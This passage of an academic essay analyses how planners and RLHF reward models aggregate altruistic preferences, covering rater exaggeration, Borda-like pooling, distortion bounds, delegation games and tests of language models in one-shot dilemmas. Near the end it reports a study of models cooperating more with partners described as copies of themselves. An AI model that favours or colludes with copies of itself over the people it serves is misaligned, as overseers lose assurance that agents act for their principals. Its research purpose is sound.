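in which u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities and every weight is positive.

To see why, suppose there are two people, so each lottery gives a pair of expected utilities. If two lotteries give the same pair, both people are indifferent between them, and by the third premise so is the planner. The planner's ranking therefore depends only on the pairs. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of her two expected utilities, and by the second premise it gives the planner the average of his. The planner's expected utility must then be a weighted sum of the two people's, plus perhaps a constant, because only such a function preserves averages. The third premise also implies that the weights are positive.

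The premises also assume that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers people who don't, such as a couple who buy a household robot to serve them both. Suppose the robot has one treat to give. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and Ben thinks it is 10%. Both would like Ann to get the treat if it rains and Ben to get it otherwise, since each then expects a 90% chance of getting it. A robot that uses one set of probabilities and fixed weights never strictly prefers this arrangement. Critch proves that a robot whose policy is Pareto optimal must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and give more weight over time to whoever predicts better. If the weights start equal and it rains, they become 9 to 1 in Ann's favour.

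Even when people agree about the probabilities, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also doesn't restrict what people care about. A planner who accepts the third premise for people's full preferences therefore has to add up their full utilities, including the parts that reflect concern for others.

### How Ben's generosity costs him his share

Suppose the planner has one unit of some good to divide, with a going to Ann and b to Ben. Each one's payoff is the square root of their share, so they benefit equally from equal shares. Ann is an egoist and Ben has α = 1:

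u(Ann) = √a and u(Ben) = √b + √a.

The sum is 2√a + √b. It is largest when giving Ann a little more would add as much to the sum as giving Ben that much less would subtract. This happens when √a = 2√b, so Ann gets 0.8 and Ben gets 0.2. If Ben had been an egoist too, each would have got half.

Ben cares about Ann, but he would still choose equal shares, which give him a utility of 1.41, over the planner's division, which gives him 1.34. The planner is in effect compromising between Ann, who wants everything, and Ben, who wants equal shares, and any such compromise gives Ann more than half.

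The theorem in the first section left utilities without a common scale, so Ben's utility might just be on the wrong scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds conditions that fix the weights. The planner rescales each person's utility so that their worst alternative scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds up the rescaled utilities. One version sets the scale using only the alternatives now available, and the other uses all those that could arise.

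The total can depend heavily on which possibilities set the utility scale. In an example from Pearce, one option gives four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but lets a fifth child die of an illness that the other option would cure. If only these two options set the scale, the extra toy counts as much for each of the four as survival does for the fifth, so the option with the extra toys has the higher total. If the scale also includes possibilities in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing.

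Ben's share changes too, though he never gets half:

- If the scale covers only ways of dividing the whole unit, Ben's utility runs from 1, when either person gets everything, to 1.41. Rescaling stretches it, and Ann gets 2/3.
- If the scale also covers leaving both with nothing, Ben's utility runs from 0 to 1.41. Rescaling shrinks it, and Ann gets about 0.85.
- If the planner makes the weights inside each person's utility add up to one, Ben's becomes ½√b + ½√a, and Ann gets 0.9.

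Nash's solution multiplies the two utilities if both people get nothing when they fail to agree. Multiplying doesn't require a common scale, and it also gives Ann about 0.85. If the utilities are added instead, with any weight w on Ann's and 1 on Ben's, the total is (1 + w)√a + √b, and maximising it makes Ann's share (1 + w)² times Ben's. The shares are equal only if w = 0, which gives Ann's preferences no weight.

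### What a selfish member gains

A person who cares about nobody else therefore benefits most from a planner who counts everybody's preferences. Everyone who cares about her adds to her weight in the total, while she adds nothing to theirs. If Ann had been as altruistic as Ben, the total would have been 2√a + 2√b and she would have got only half.

An egoist's advantage shrinks when altruists spread their concern over a large group. Suppose five housemates divide one unit, and all but one egoist count everyone's payoff equally. The egoist's payoff has a total weight of 5 and each altruist's has 4, so she gets 28% and they get 18% each. In a group of a hundred with one egoist, she gets only about 2% more than each of the others. Concentrated affection has a much larger effect. Someone with nine devoted friends has a total weight of 10 and gets a hundred times as much as someone whom nobody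 else cares about, who has a weight of 1.

One defence of this result is that altruists get part of what they want whenever the planner helps the people they care about, so it makes sense to give their own comfort less priority. On this view, any bad incentives are a practical matter to be dealt with when people decide what to tell the planner. The first part of this defence fails for Ben, who gives up more than he would choose to. This holds at any altruism weight α, because Ben would choose to make Ann's share α² times his own, whereas the planner makes it (1 + α)² times his own.

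Altruists can also have an incentive to lie. If Ben pretends to be selfish, the planner adds √a and √b and gives each of them half, which is the division Ben thinks best for the two of them together. He would be lying out of the same concern for both of them that the planner wanted to take into account. If people could choose their preferences before the planner took charge, nobody would want to be the first to become an altruist.

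### Which preferences should count

If Ben cares about Ann's welfare, a planner who adds their utilities together counts her welfare twice. This is a mistake if he is trying to add up welfare. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) attributes this objection to Paul Milgrom in 1993. But if the planner is adding up the satisfaction of preferences, he can say that he has counted each wish once, because Ann's wish for her own welfare and Ben's wish for it belong to different people. He would count two neighbours who both want a park in the same way.

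BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that people's right to equal consideration requires a planner to respect personal preferences and ignore external ones, partly to avoid double counting.

Much of this argument's force comes from cases of malice. Suppose Ann and Ben are both egoists, but Carl, who gets none of the good, dislikes Ben and gives Ben's payoff a weight of −1/2. The planner's total is then √a + ½√b, so Ben gets 0.2, the same share as when he is generous.

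Harsanyi would have excluded Carl's preference but not Ben's, because his essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982) leaves antisocial preferences such as malice and envy out of the total. Ben would then no longer lose out because of Carl's preference, but he could still lose out because of his own generosity. Ng goes further and argues that a planner should ignore concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious, where it makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. Any pleasure Ben takes in Ann's good fortune would still count, because it is part of his own welfare.

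Cleaning up preferences before adding them is often called laundering, a term Goodin uses as a chapter title in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. The planner can launder preferences and keep Harsanyi's theorem. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* describes a view on which the moral ranking satisfies the strong Pareto condition for people's laundered preferences. If Ben's laundered utility is √b, the planner adds √a and √b with equal weights and divides the good equally.

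### What exclusion overrides

Equal shares happen to be what Ben wanted. A parent who cares more about her child than about herself is less fortunate. Let her utility be √p + 2√c, where p is her share and c is her child's, and let the child care only about his own share. Depending on what the planner adds up, the children and Anns of the world get the following:

| | Ann's share | Child's share |
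|---|---|---|
| Full utilities | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Full utilities, rescaled from 0 to 1 over the possible divisions | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Payoffs only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The altruist's own choice | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the planner counts everything, the child gets more than even his mother would give him. If the planner counts only payoffs, the child gets half, although both he and his mother would prefer him to have 0.8. The planner then overrules the only two people affected because he has ignored what the mother cares about most.

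A defender of exclusion can let her correct this herself. If she gets half, she can give her child another 0.3, and they reach the division they both prefer. Ben also gets half and keeps it. This arrangement is attractive when people can give away what they receive, but it doesn't help when the planner is choosing something indivisible, such as where a family will live. It also works less well when several people care about the same child, because each would rather another did the giving.

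Excluding what people want for others leaves nothing to count for some people. The two donors who cared most about malaria and rainforests had utilities that didn't include their own comfort at all, so a planner who counts only what each of them wants for herself will find no reason to fund either cause, or clean water.

The planner also needs to separate people's concern for themselves from their concern for others, and their choices may not reveal how. Mori gives the example of three people who must each get one of three houses. The first person's utility is 2 if she gets house *a*, 1 if she gets *b* and 0 if she gets *c*. She may like *a* best, or she may personally enjoy *c* most, with a payoff of 2 against 0 for *a*, and want *a* because of what that leaves for the others. Both accounts give the same total utility for her in every allocation, because she can't change houses without somebody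 else changing too. Choosing a school raises a similar problem, since a student may want a school because of who else will go there.

### Letting concern for others set the weights

Mori proposes a middle course. His planner may use people's concern for others, but only to decide how much weight each person gets.

The argument starts with a condition called individual sovereignty. If two lotteries differ only in what may happen to one person, the planner must prefer whichever lottery that person prefers. Suppose Ann would gain 1 from gambling with her own money, and ten neighbours who disapprove would each lose 0.2. The sum of their utilities would fall by 1, so a planner who counts everything equally would stop her, but sovereignty requires the planner to let her gamble.

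The first theorem also assumes that Ann doesn't care how her own luck is correlated with other people's. Her utility then splits into a part about her own outcome and a part about everyone else's. This excludes anyone who wants to share another person's fate, such as the agent Fudenberg and Levine described. If everyone is like Ann and the planner satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, then he respects sovereignty if and only if his utility is a positively weighted sum of the *self-regarding* parts. He must share Ann's attitude to her own outcomes, whatever happens to the others, so he can choose only how much weight her outcomes get relative to theirs.

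Under the theorem, the neighbours can't overrule Ann about her own life, but Ben's generosity can still double her weight. The total that gave Ann 0.8, 2√a + √b, satisfies sovereignty because it is a positively weighted sum of her payoff and Ben's.

The theorem may not apply to this problem. If the planner must hand out the whole unit, he can't change Ann's share without changing Ben's, so no two lotteries differ only in what may happen to one person, and sovereignty places no restriction on him. If he may leave some of the unit unused, he can change one share at a time, and the theorem holds. For the same reason, sovereignty places no restriction on a planner who has as many houses as people and must fill every house. If there is even one spare house, the theorem holds.

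Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto condition and reach the opposite result. They show that the planner's preferences must then closely match people's own ethical views. If people dislike income inequality among strangers, this tightly limits how much inequality the planner may accept, and if people are paternalistic about one another's choices, the planner must be paternalistic too.

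Simple arithmetic suggests why other-regarding preferences can dominate. Suppose each person in a population of a million gives each stranger's payoff a weight of a thousandth. Ann's payoff then gets a weight of 1 from her own utility and a total of about 1,000 from everyone else's. As Mori says, the two results complement each other. A planner largely ignores what people want for themselves if she respects unanimous preferences, and what they want for others if she respects sovereignty. Amartya Sen found a similar conflict between the Pareto condition and individual liberty in 1970.

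Mori's second theorem tells the planner how to choose the weights. It assumes that there are at least three people and that each of them gives some positive weight to everyone's self-regarding utility, including that of people they barely care about. The rule must meet three conditions:

- When a decision affects only some people, the planner ignores what anyone thinks about the rest.
- If everyone has the same preferences, the planner adopts them.
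- It makes no difference who holds which preferences.

Only one rule meets all three conditions. The planner sets each person's weight to the geometric mean of the weights that everyone, including that person, gives them. With three people, this is the cube root of the product of the three weights. Rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 violates the first condition, because the influence of Carl's views about Ann and Ben then depends on how much he cares about everyone else.

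The geometric rule can still reject a change that everyone favours. In one of Mori's examples, the first person gives all three people a weight of 1. The second and third do the same, except that they give each other 1/8. The planner's weights are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the first person could give up 11 so that each of the others gained 10, she would favour this by 9, and each of the others would favour it by 0.25. The planner would reject it, because −11 + 5 + 5 = −1.

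It also rewards selfishness more than simple addition does. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat divide one unit, with square-root payoffs as before. Ben and Cat give all three payoffs a weight of 1, while Ann gives her own a weight of 1 and each of theirs a weight of 0.001. The geometric mean of the three people's weights is 1 for Ann's payoff and 0.1 for each of the others, so Ann gets 98% of the good. Adding up the three full utilities would have given her 53%. The difference arises largely because the third condition makes the planner treat Ann's preference for herself as an impartial judgement that she matters a thousand times as much as each of the others.

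Mori worries about prejudice. If people give others less weight because of their race, gender or class, so will the planner. People with many friends or large families will also count for more. He suggests that courts and constitutions, which respond less directly to people's preferences than legislatures do, can protect those who lose out. A rule against discrimination wouldn't help Ben and Cat, though, because Ann isn't prejudiced against them. They need a planner who gives everyone's payoff the same weight. Sovereignty allows this, but such a planner makes no use of their concern for one another.

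## What human feedback puts into a learned objective

A company that trains a chatbot on many people's judgements must combine them into one ranking of what the system might do, which is much the same task that Harsanyi's planner faces. Leading companies mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method produces a learned objective, a formula that scores any answer the system could give, and training then makes high-scoring answers more common. If the people who supply the judgements care about one another or about third parties, the formula reflects that concern, and it might also reproduce the failures of altruists who maximise.

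### From comparisons to a trained system

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the method in three steps:

1. People called raters see a prompt and two answers from the system, and say which answer better meets some criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives every answer a number called its reward. They choose the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.
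3. They adjust the system so that it gives high-reward answers more often.

The second step needs an assumption about how rewards show up in choices. Engineers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, a rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Engineers use the formula in reverse. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1. Engineers therefore infer how strongly raters prefer A from how consistently they choose it. A rater who is quite sure that A is slightly better looks the same as one who thinks it is much better.

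In the third step, engineers look for the system that maximises

expected reward − λ × drift from the starting model,

where the starting model is the system as it was before this step, and λ is the strength of the penalty. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero only if the two systems answer alike. The best system gives each answer a probability proportional to

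starting probability × e^(reward/λ).

With two possible answers, A and B, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d/λ), where d is A's reward minus B's and λ is the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model. A small λ therefore turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. Without the penalty, the system would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the fitted reward as its utility function.

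### Whose welfare the raters judge

Many of the comparisons that raters make are about other people, though a rater comparing two recipes may be thinking of her own dinner. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses four sets of human choices, three of which concern what should happen to others. In one, respondents each made about 400 choices between two kidney patients, who differed in features such as waiting time and years of life they would gain. In another, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices between possible recipients of food, who differed in poverty, distance and past donations. The third comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which uses trolley problems in which people choose which of two groups to save, with characters that include doctors, criminals and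 dogs. The fourth set consists of choices between chatbot answers.

The respondents who choose which patient gets a kidney receive nothing themselves either way, so their choices reflect only their concern for other people. Any reward that engineers fit to those choices also reflects only that concern.

Wojtowicz and colleagues define a rater's "welfare" as how well a system satisfies her preferences, and they count her as harmed if it does so less well than a coin toss would. In the kidney data, this measures how far the system agrees with the respondents, and it leaves out the welfare of the patient who goes without a kidney.

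### Several raters, one decider

Neither this work nor the other RLHF research described below directly tests whether a learned objective inherits the three failures. The answers that follow are derivations from the training formula.

Collective self-defeat needs at least two agents who each take the other's choice as given, so it cannot happen to a single system that controls every act. Suppose such a system chooses for both players in Game 2 and its reward is their total payoff. The total is 8 if both cooperate and 5 or 6 otherwise, so it has both cooperate, and pessimistic beliefs cannot lead it to mutual defection. In Game 3, the overgenerous players with α = 2 both cooperated and got 2 each. The sum of their utilities is 12 if both cooperate, 15 if one does and 18 if neither does, so a system that maximises this sum has both defect, and each gets 3. For the donors who care most about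 malaria and rainforests, it would fund clean water twice, for a total utility of 8 instead of 6.

Self-defeat can still arise among the raters, who decide separately what to report. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the system averages the ratings, she can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 she thinks is right.

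When everyone does this, everyone can lose. Suppose three raters judge three kinds of case. In each, one of them thinks "yes" is better by 3 and the other two think "no" is better by 1, and each rater has the strong opinion in a different case. The system adds up the strengths they report, which can be anything up to 3 in either direction:

- If all three are honest, the sum in each case is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the system always says yes. Compared with always saying no, each rater gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.
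- If one rater reports all her opinions at full strength, she wins all three cases and gains 3, while the others each lose 1.
- If all three exaggerate, the sum in each case is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. The system always says no, and each gains nothing.

Exaggerating never sets back a rater's own aims, whatever the others do. But when all three exaggerate, each does worse by those aims than if all had been honest. The aims may be entirely altruistic, since the cases could be about patients.

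Raters who only pick one of two answers can also exaggerate, by choosing more consistently than their real preferences warrant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always benefits the rater under pooled RLHF when raters' choices are noisy. If everyone already chooses with perfect consistency, only the direction of each opinion counts, so lying no longer helps, but the system cannot tell strong opinions from weak ones. In practice, a hired rater who is one of thousands and doesn't know how the company will use her answers has little reason to lie.

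### Two equal applicants

Suppose a system must choose between two equally deserving applicants, Ann and Ben, for one place. The starting model picks each of them half the time. After fitting, the reward for choosing Ann is 0.01 higher than the reward for choosing Ben. With λ = 0.1, the trained system picks Ann with probability

1/(1 + e^(−0.01/0.1)) = 52.5%.

With λ = 0.001, the system picks Ann about 99.995% of the time. Even at λ = 0.1, it picks her every time if an operator sets it to always give its most probable answer.

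A gap of 0.01 could easily be an accident. It means 50.25% of raters chose Ann, and with 10,000 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the share by half a percentage point. If the applicants have identical descriptions and the reward depends only on those descriptions, the gap is exactly zero. But a reward model that reads ordinary text may also respond to the applicants' names or their order.

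More and better data would shrink the gap but would not show that the system should give Ann and Ben equal chances. A rater who would insist on a coin toss and a rater who doesn't care how the system chooses both pick Ann about half the time, because the only question they get is "Ann or Ben?" Since their answers are the same, no fitting method can tell the two raters apart.

The penalty does favour mixing. If the rewards are equal and λ is 0.1, choosing Ann for certain incurs a penalty of 0.069, while keeping the even mix incurs none. The lottery therefore scores strictly higher on the training objective, just as Machina's mother strictly prefers it, but only because the starting model chose evenly between Ann and Ben. If the starting model had picked Ben 90% of the time, training with equal rewards would keep his chance at 90%.

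Conitzer and colleagues suggest that raters could compare probability distributions over answers instead of single answers. They note that language models already answer at random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. But they expect raters to find distributions hard to compare. The usual training step also scores one answer at a time, so it would have to change to use a reward that depends on the answers' probabilities.

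A simpler remedy is to let raters judge "draw lots between them" as a single answer, which raters who care about fair chances can prefer. Suppose it earns a reward 0.5 higher than naming either applicant. If the starting model suggests drawing lots 1% of the time and λ is 0.1, the trained system suggests it 60% of the time. This remedy works like Broome's redescription of the mother's options and has the same weakness, since a system with no record of the draw will recommend another one when the loser asks again. Raters also have to see the answer before they can prefer it, and at the starting rate of 1%, only about 2% of random pairs of answers will contain it.

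### When pooling counts someone twice

Whether pooled ratings double-count anyone depends on who the raters are and what they report. Suppose Ann and Ben share an assistant that picks their evening plans. Plan A is worth 3 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and plan B is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Ann is an egoist and Ben has α = 1. Both choose many times, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the engineers pool their choices:

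| | Ann picks A | Ben picks A | Pooled share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their own payoffs | 95% | 2% | 49% |
| Both report their full utilities | 95% | 27% | 61% |

If Ben considers only his own evening, the system very slightly favours plan B, which has the larger total payoff. If he reports his actual preference, which includes his concern for Ann, the system clearly favours plan A, even though he still prefers B. His concern for Ann keeps him from getting what he prefers, as it did when the planner divided a good between them.

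The same thing can happen when raters report only which option they prefer. Suppose an option raises Ann's payoff by 3 and lowers the payoff of each of her five friends by 1, and each friend gives Ann's payoff a weight of 1/2. All six vote for it, and the total payoff falls by 2. If the friends voted on their own payoffs, the option would lose by five votes to one. Planners who respect unanimous preferences disagree with planners who count only what people want for themselves about whether it should lose.

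In both examples the raters are among the people affected, but the kidney respondents are not. If the respondents each care equally about two patients, the pooled reward gives the two equal weight, however many respondents there are. A patient would gain extra weight only if some respondents favoured her, for example because they were her relatives.

Ordinary chatbot training is closer to the kidney case. Developers, who have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, ask which answer is more helpful, not which one the rater would like for herself. The risk is greater when a system learns from its own users, especially users who know one another. The wording of the question also matters. "Which is better for you?" is a question about payoffs, "Which do you prefer?" is about utilities, and "Which is fairer?" calls for a judgement that may be neither. Conitzer and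 colleagues treat the relation between what raters say and what they prefer as an open question for RLHF.

### What pooling does to strong opinions

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel, even when it counts nobody twice. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that reward models fitted to pooled comparisons in effect rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. Conitzer and colleagues object that near-copies, which are common among chatbot answers, badly distort this rule. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so A ranks first. If we add a copy of B that everyone thinks is slightly worse than B, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B ranks first because it wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, an average of 70%.

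Other voting rules would give different results. In an example with 23 voters and three options, Conitzer and colleagues show that Borda count and two other well-known rules each choose a different winner. They propose that developers choose a rule openly, for instance by having a jury rank the answers, then combining the rankings before fitting the reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how much pooling can harm a minority with strong feelings. Suppose 70% of people like an option slightly, by 1, and 30% dislike it by 10. The average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But those who like it choose it 73% of the time and those who dislike it almost never do, so it wins 51% of comparisons and gets a positive reward. It would still win if the minority disliked it by a million, because they already reject it almost every time. Under some assumptions about the data,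 Aouad and colleagues prove that the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's preferences that gives the least weight to those who choose most consistently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad this can get in the worst case. It measures a method's distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, someone who gives one answer a utility of 1 and another 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

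Some distortion is unavoidable, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. For some population, then, every method may deliver only about 40% of the best average utility. RLHF does worse for large β. Its distortion is at least roughly β without a limit on drift, and with one it can grow exponentially in β or have no bound at all, depending on how engineers choose the pairs. A rival method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves about β/2 in every case. It looks for the mix of answers that does best against its strongest rival mix, judged by how often raters prefer one to the other.

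These are worst cases, and they concern only average utility. Nash learning would not help with Ann and Ben, because if 50.25% of raters choose Ann and nothing limits drift, the best mix is to pick her every time.

Aouad and colleagues' own remedy, the sign estimator, fits rewards so that their order agrees with as many of the raters' choices as possible, and ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. They prove that it recovers the order of people's average utilities if individual differences are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an option more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. In tests on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry, the standard method disagreed with the population's average preferences in 12% of comparisons and the sign estimator in 8%. But the sign estimator would not help the minority in the 70–30 example,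 where opinions are lopsided and the option the minority dislikes wins 51% of the choices.

### Tracing who gains and who loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a way to measure how any of these rules treats each rater. Suppose a system allocates kidneys, and raters care only about years of life gained and years already waited. The system's patients gain 2 more years of life on average than patients picked by coin toss, but have waited 1 year less, so the system's impact is the pair (2, −1). A rater who gives the two features weights of 1 and 0.5 scores this impact at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Another, with weights of 0.2 and 1, scores it at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so she would prefer the coin toss.

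A system's possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and each rater's score is a linear function of the impact. Finding the system with the highest average score is therefore a linear programme, which computers can solve routinely. A designer can also add conditions, such as "no rater's score may be below zero".

Seen this way, pooled RLHF has the same average impact as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she would have given. The proof assumes that the training questions are typical of those the system will meet, and that the system chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as it would with λ = 1 and a starting model that gives every option equal probability. The system then chooses an option that 70% of raters prefer 70% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it would choose that option 99.98% of the time, and the minority would lose nearly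 all of its share of the decisions.

The lottery is costly when people disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how far its average score falls below the maximum if each rater always makes the choice she prefers. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question:

| Choices about | Majority margin | Loss from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
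| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

People judging kidney patients and food recipients mostly agreed on which features count in someone's favour but differed over how much they count. In the trolley problems and the chatbot comparisons, people often also disagreed about whether a feature counts for or against.

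RLHF scored below a coin toss for some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, and so did the system with the highest average score. Setting a minimum score for each rater removes these cases but lowers the average, mostly because of a few people with unusual preferences. Such a minimum protects people's opinions, so in the kidney data it would give extra weight to a respondent with eccentric views about patients, which might harm the patients.

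Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a public-spirit rule, which asks people to accept some loss for the sake of others. It chooses the system with the highest average score, provided that for every rater

(1 − γ) × her loss ≤ γ × the average gain,

where both are relative to some reference, such as the status quo. With γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. With γ = 0.2 and an average gain of 1, a rater may lose up to 0.25, and with γ = 0.5 she may lose up to 1. The ratio γ/(1 − γ) works much like an altruism weight, except that the designer sets it for everyone. If the raters have already reported their concern for others, the rule adds more concern on top, which may be more than they feel. The experiments with the four data sets do not include this rule, so how it would perform on them is unknown.

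The framework assumes that each rater's utility is linear in the features that describe an option. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only in the kidney data, and ignoring them there would have lost about 1% of the achievable score. But a rater's score is also linear in the system's *probabilities*, as the independence axiom requires, so a respondent who wants two equal patients to have equal chances cannot express this through her weights.

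### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the problem begins with treating preferences as the learning target. They argue that preferences derive from people's values and reasons, that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They object to the completeness axiom because a system that ranks every pair of options may reliably steer towards an outcome that nobody has yet formed a preference for.

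A rater may be unable to compare Ann and Ben because Ann has more talent and Ben has worked harder. The comparison forces her to pick one, fitting turns her picks into a gap of 0.01 between their scores, and a weak penalty turns that gap into a nearly certain choice. A system with incomplete preferences could treat the choice as unsettled and leave it to a person or a random draw.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For systems with wider uses, they propose standards that suit the system's social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and want everyone with a stake to negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the field has been slow to respond to such criticism. It reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human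 values, published between 2016 and 2024, and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

Standards could avoid two of the failures. A standard for choosing applicants might require a random draw whenever two candidates are within a set margin, so that a gap of 0.01 would no longer decide who is chosen. A rater who judges whether an answer meets the standard also does not have to say what she wants for herself or her friends, which leaves less room for double counting. But people who disagree about patients will probably disagree about standards for choosing patients, and will then need a rule to settle that. A negotiation can end in more than one reasonable bargain, as Ann and Ben found when each could help the other.

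Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also prefer many AI systems with different standards to one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences. Many systems could suit different people and purposes better, but there would again be several decision-makers, without the protection a single system gives against collective self-defeat.

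## How trained systems behave when they meet each other

A single system that makes every choice avoids collective self-defeat, but people increasingly rely on many systems that affect one another. Whether considerate training keeps these systems out of the altruists' traps depends partly on how their aims are related. Two copies of a model with α = 1 have the same aim, since each wants the largest total payoff, but two copies with α = 1/2 have different aims because each counts a different player as itself. Different models trained on similar human judgements may have similar aims but find each other harder to predict. Like the donors who cared most about malaria and rainforests, agents that serve different people have conflicting aims, even if each serves its own person perfectly.

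### Perfect control and poor cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people, whom they call principals, who each hand their choices to an agent. They distinguish control, which concerns one agent and its principal, from cooperation, which concerns all the agents together. Either can fail through poor alignment or poor capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
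|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the agent want what its principal wants? | How close does the agent come to its best reply to the others? |
| Cooperation | How similar are the agents' preferences? | How far do the agents improve on their worst equilibrium? |

In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coastal road, worth 2. Congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coastal road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, whereas they would have averaged 4 if they had split up. The passengers do worse on average even if each car's preferences match its passenger's exactly and neither car ever miscalculates.

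Sourbut and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can be almost as large as the payoffs allow, even when control is perfect and the game has only one equilibrium. It can stay that large as the agents' preferences become more alike, provided that the number of available acts also grows. In Game 2 with α = 1, the two agents' preferences are identical, so if both defect, the only failure is in their collective capability. That capability is then 1/9 on Sourbut and colleagues' scale, rather than zero, because the mixed equilibrium, where each agent cooperates a quarter of the time, is slightly worse than mutual defection.

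Agents that cooperate perfectly can also give one principal's welfare too much weight. If Ann's and Ben's assistants agree to maximise the sum of their learned objectives, but Ann's objective assigns ten times as much value to the same benefit, the assistants will favour Ann. Sourbut and colleagues show that the result is still Pareto optimal for the principals, but that it maximises their total welfare only if the two objectives are on matching scales. Harsanyi's planner had the same difficulty, because people's utilities must be put on a common scale before they are added.

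### Language models in one-shot dilemmas

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly defect when they play a dilemma once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Another was a public-goods game in which each of three players keeps 1 or contributes it, and each contribution gives 1/2 to every player. Both large and small models defected throughout.

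In both games, an altruist who puts a weight above 1/2 on others' payoffs should cooperate whatever she expects them to do. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, while contributing in the other game lowers her payoff by a net 1/2 and raises the others' by 1 in total. So the models acted as if their weight were 1/2 or less. This is poor evidence of how much training made them care about people, because Tewolde and colleagues instructed them to pursue selfish goals, and an obedient model would then defect however considerate it otherwise was.

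Tewolde and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models that reason at length before answering cooperated less than other models. Their own experiment found no such difference, but the models that didn't reason at length defected every time, so the ones that did could hardly have cooperated less.

Cooperation became common when the experimenters changed the game. They tried repeated play, reputations, contracts that specify payments between the players, and mediators to whom a player can delegate her choice. Contracts and mediators worked best. Suppose a mediator in Game 1 announces that he will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and if both delegate, each gets 3 instead of 1. Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed.

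The models usually justified their choices by self-interest, so these mechanisms worked for the reason they should work for egoists. None of the four mechanisms is plain conversation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an unenforced promise would affect models as it affected the people in Amsterdam.

### Copies and near-copies

Copies of a model have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the results were:

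| | Cooperation at 0% similarity | Cooperation at 100% similarity |
|---|---|---|
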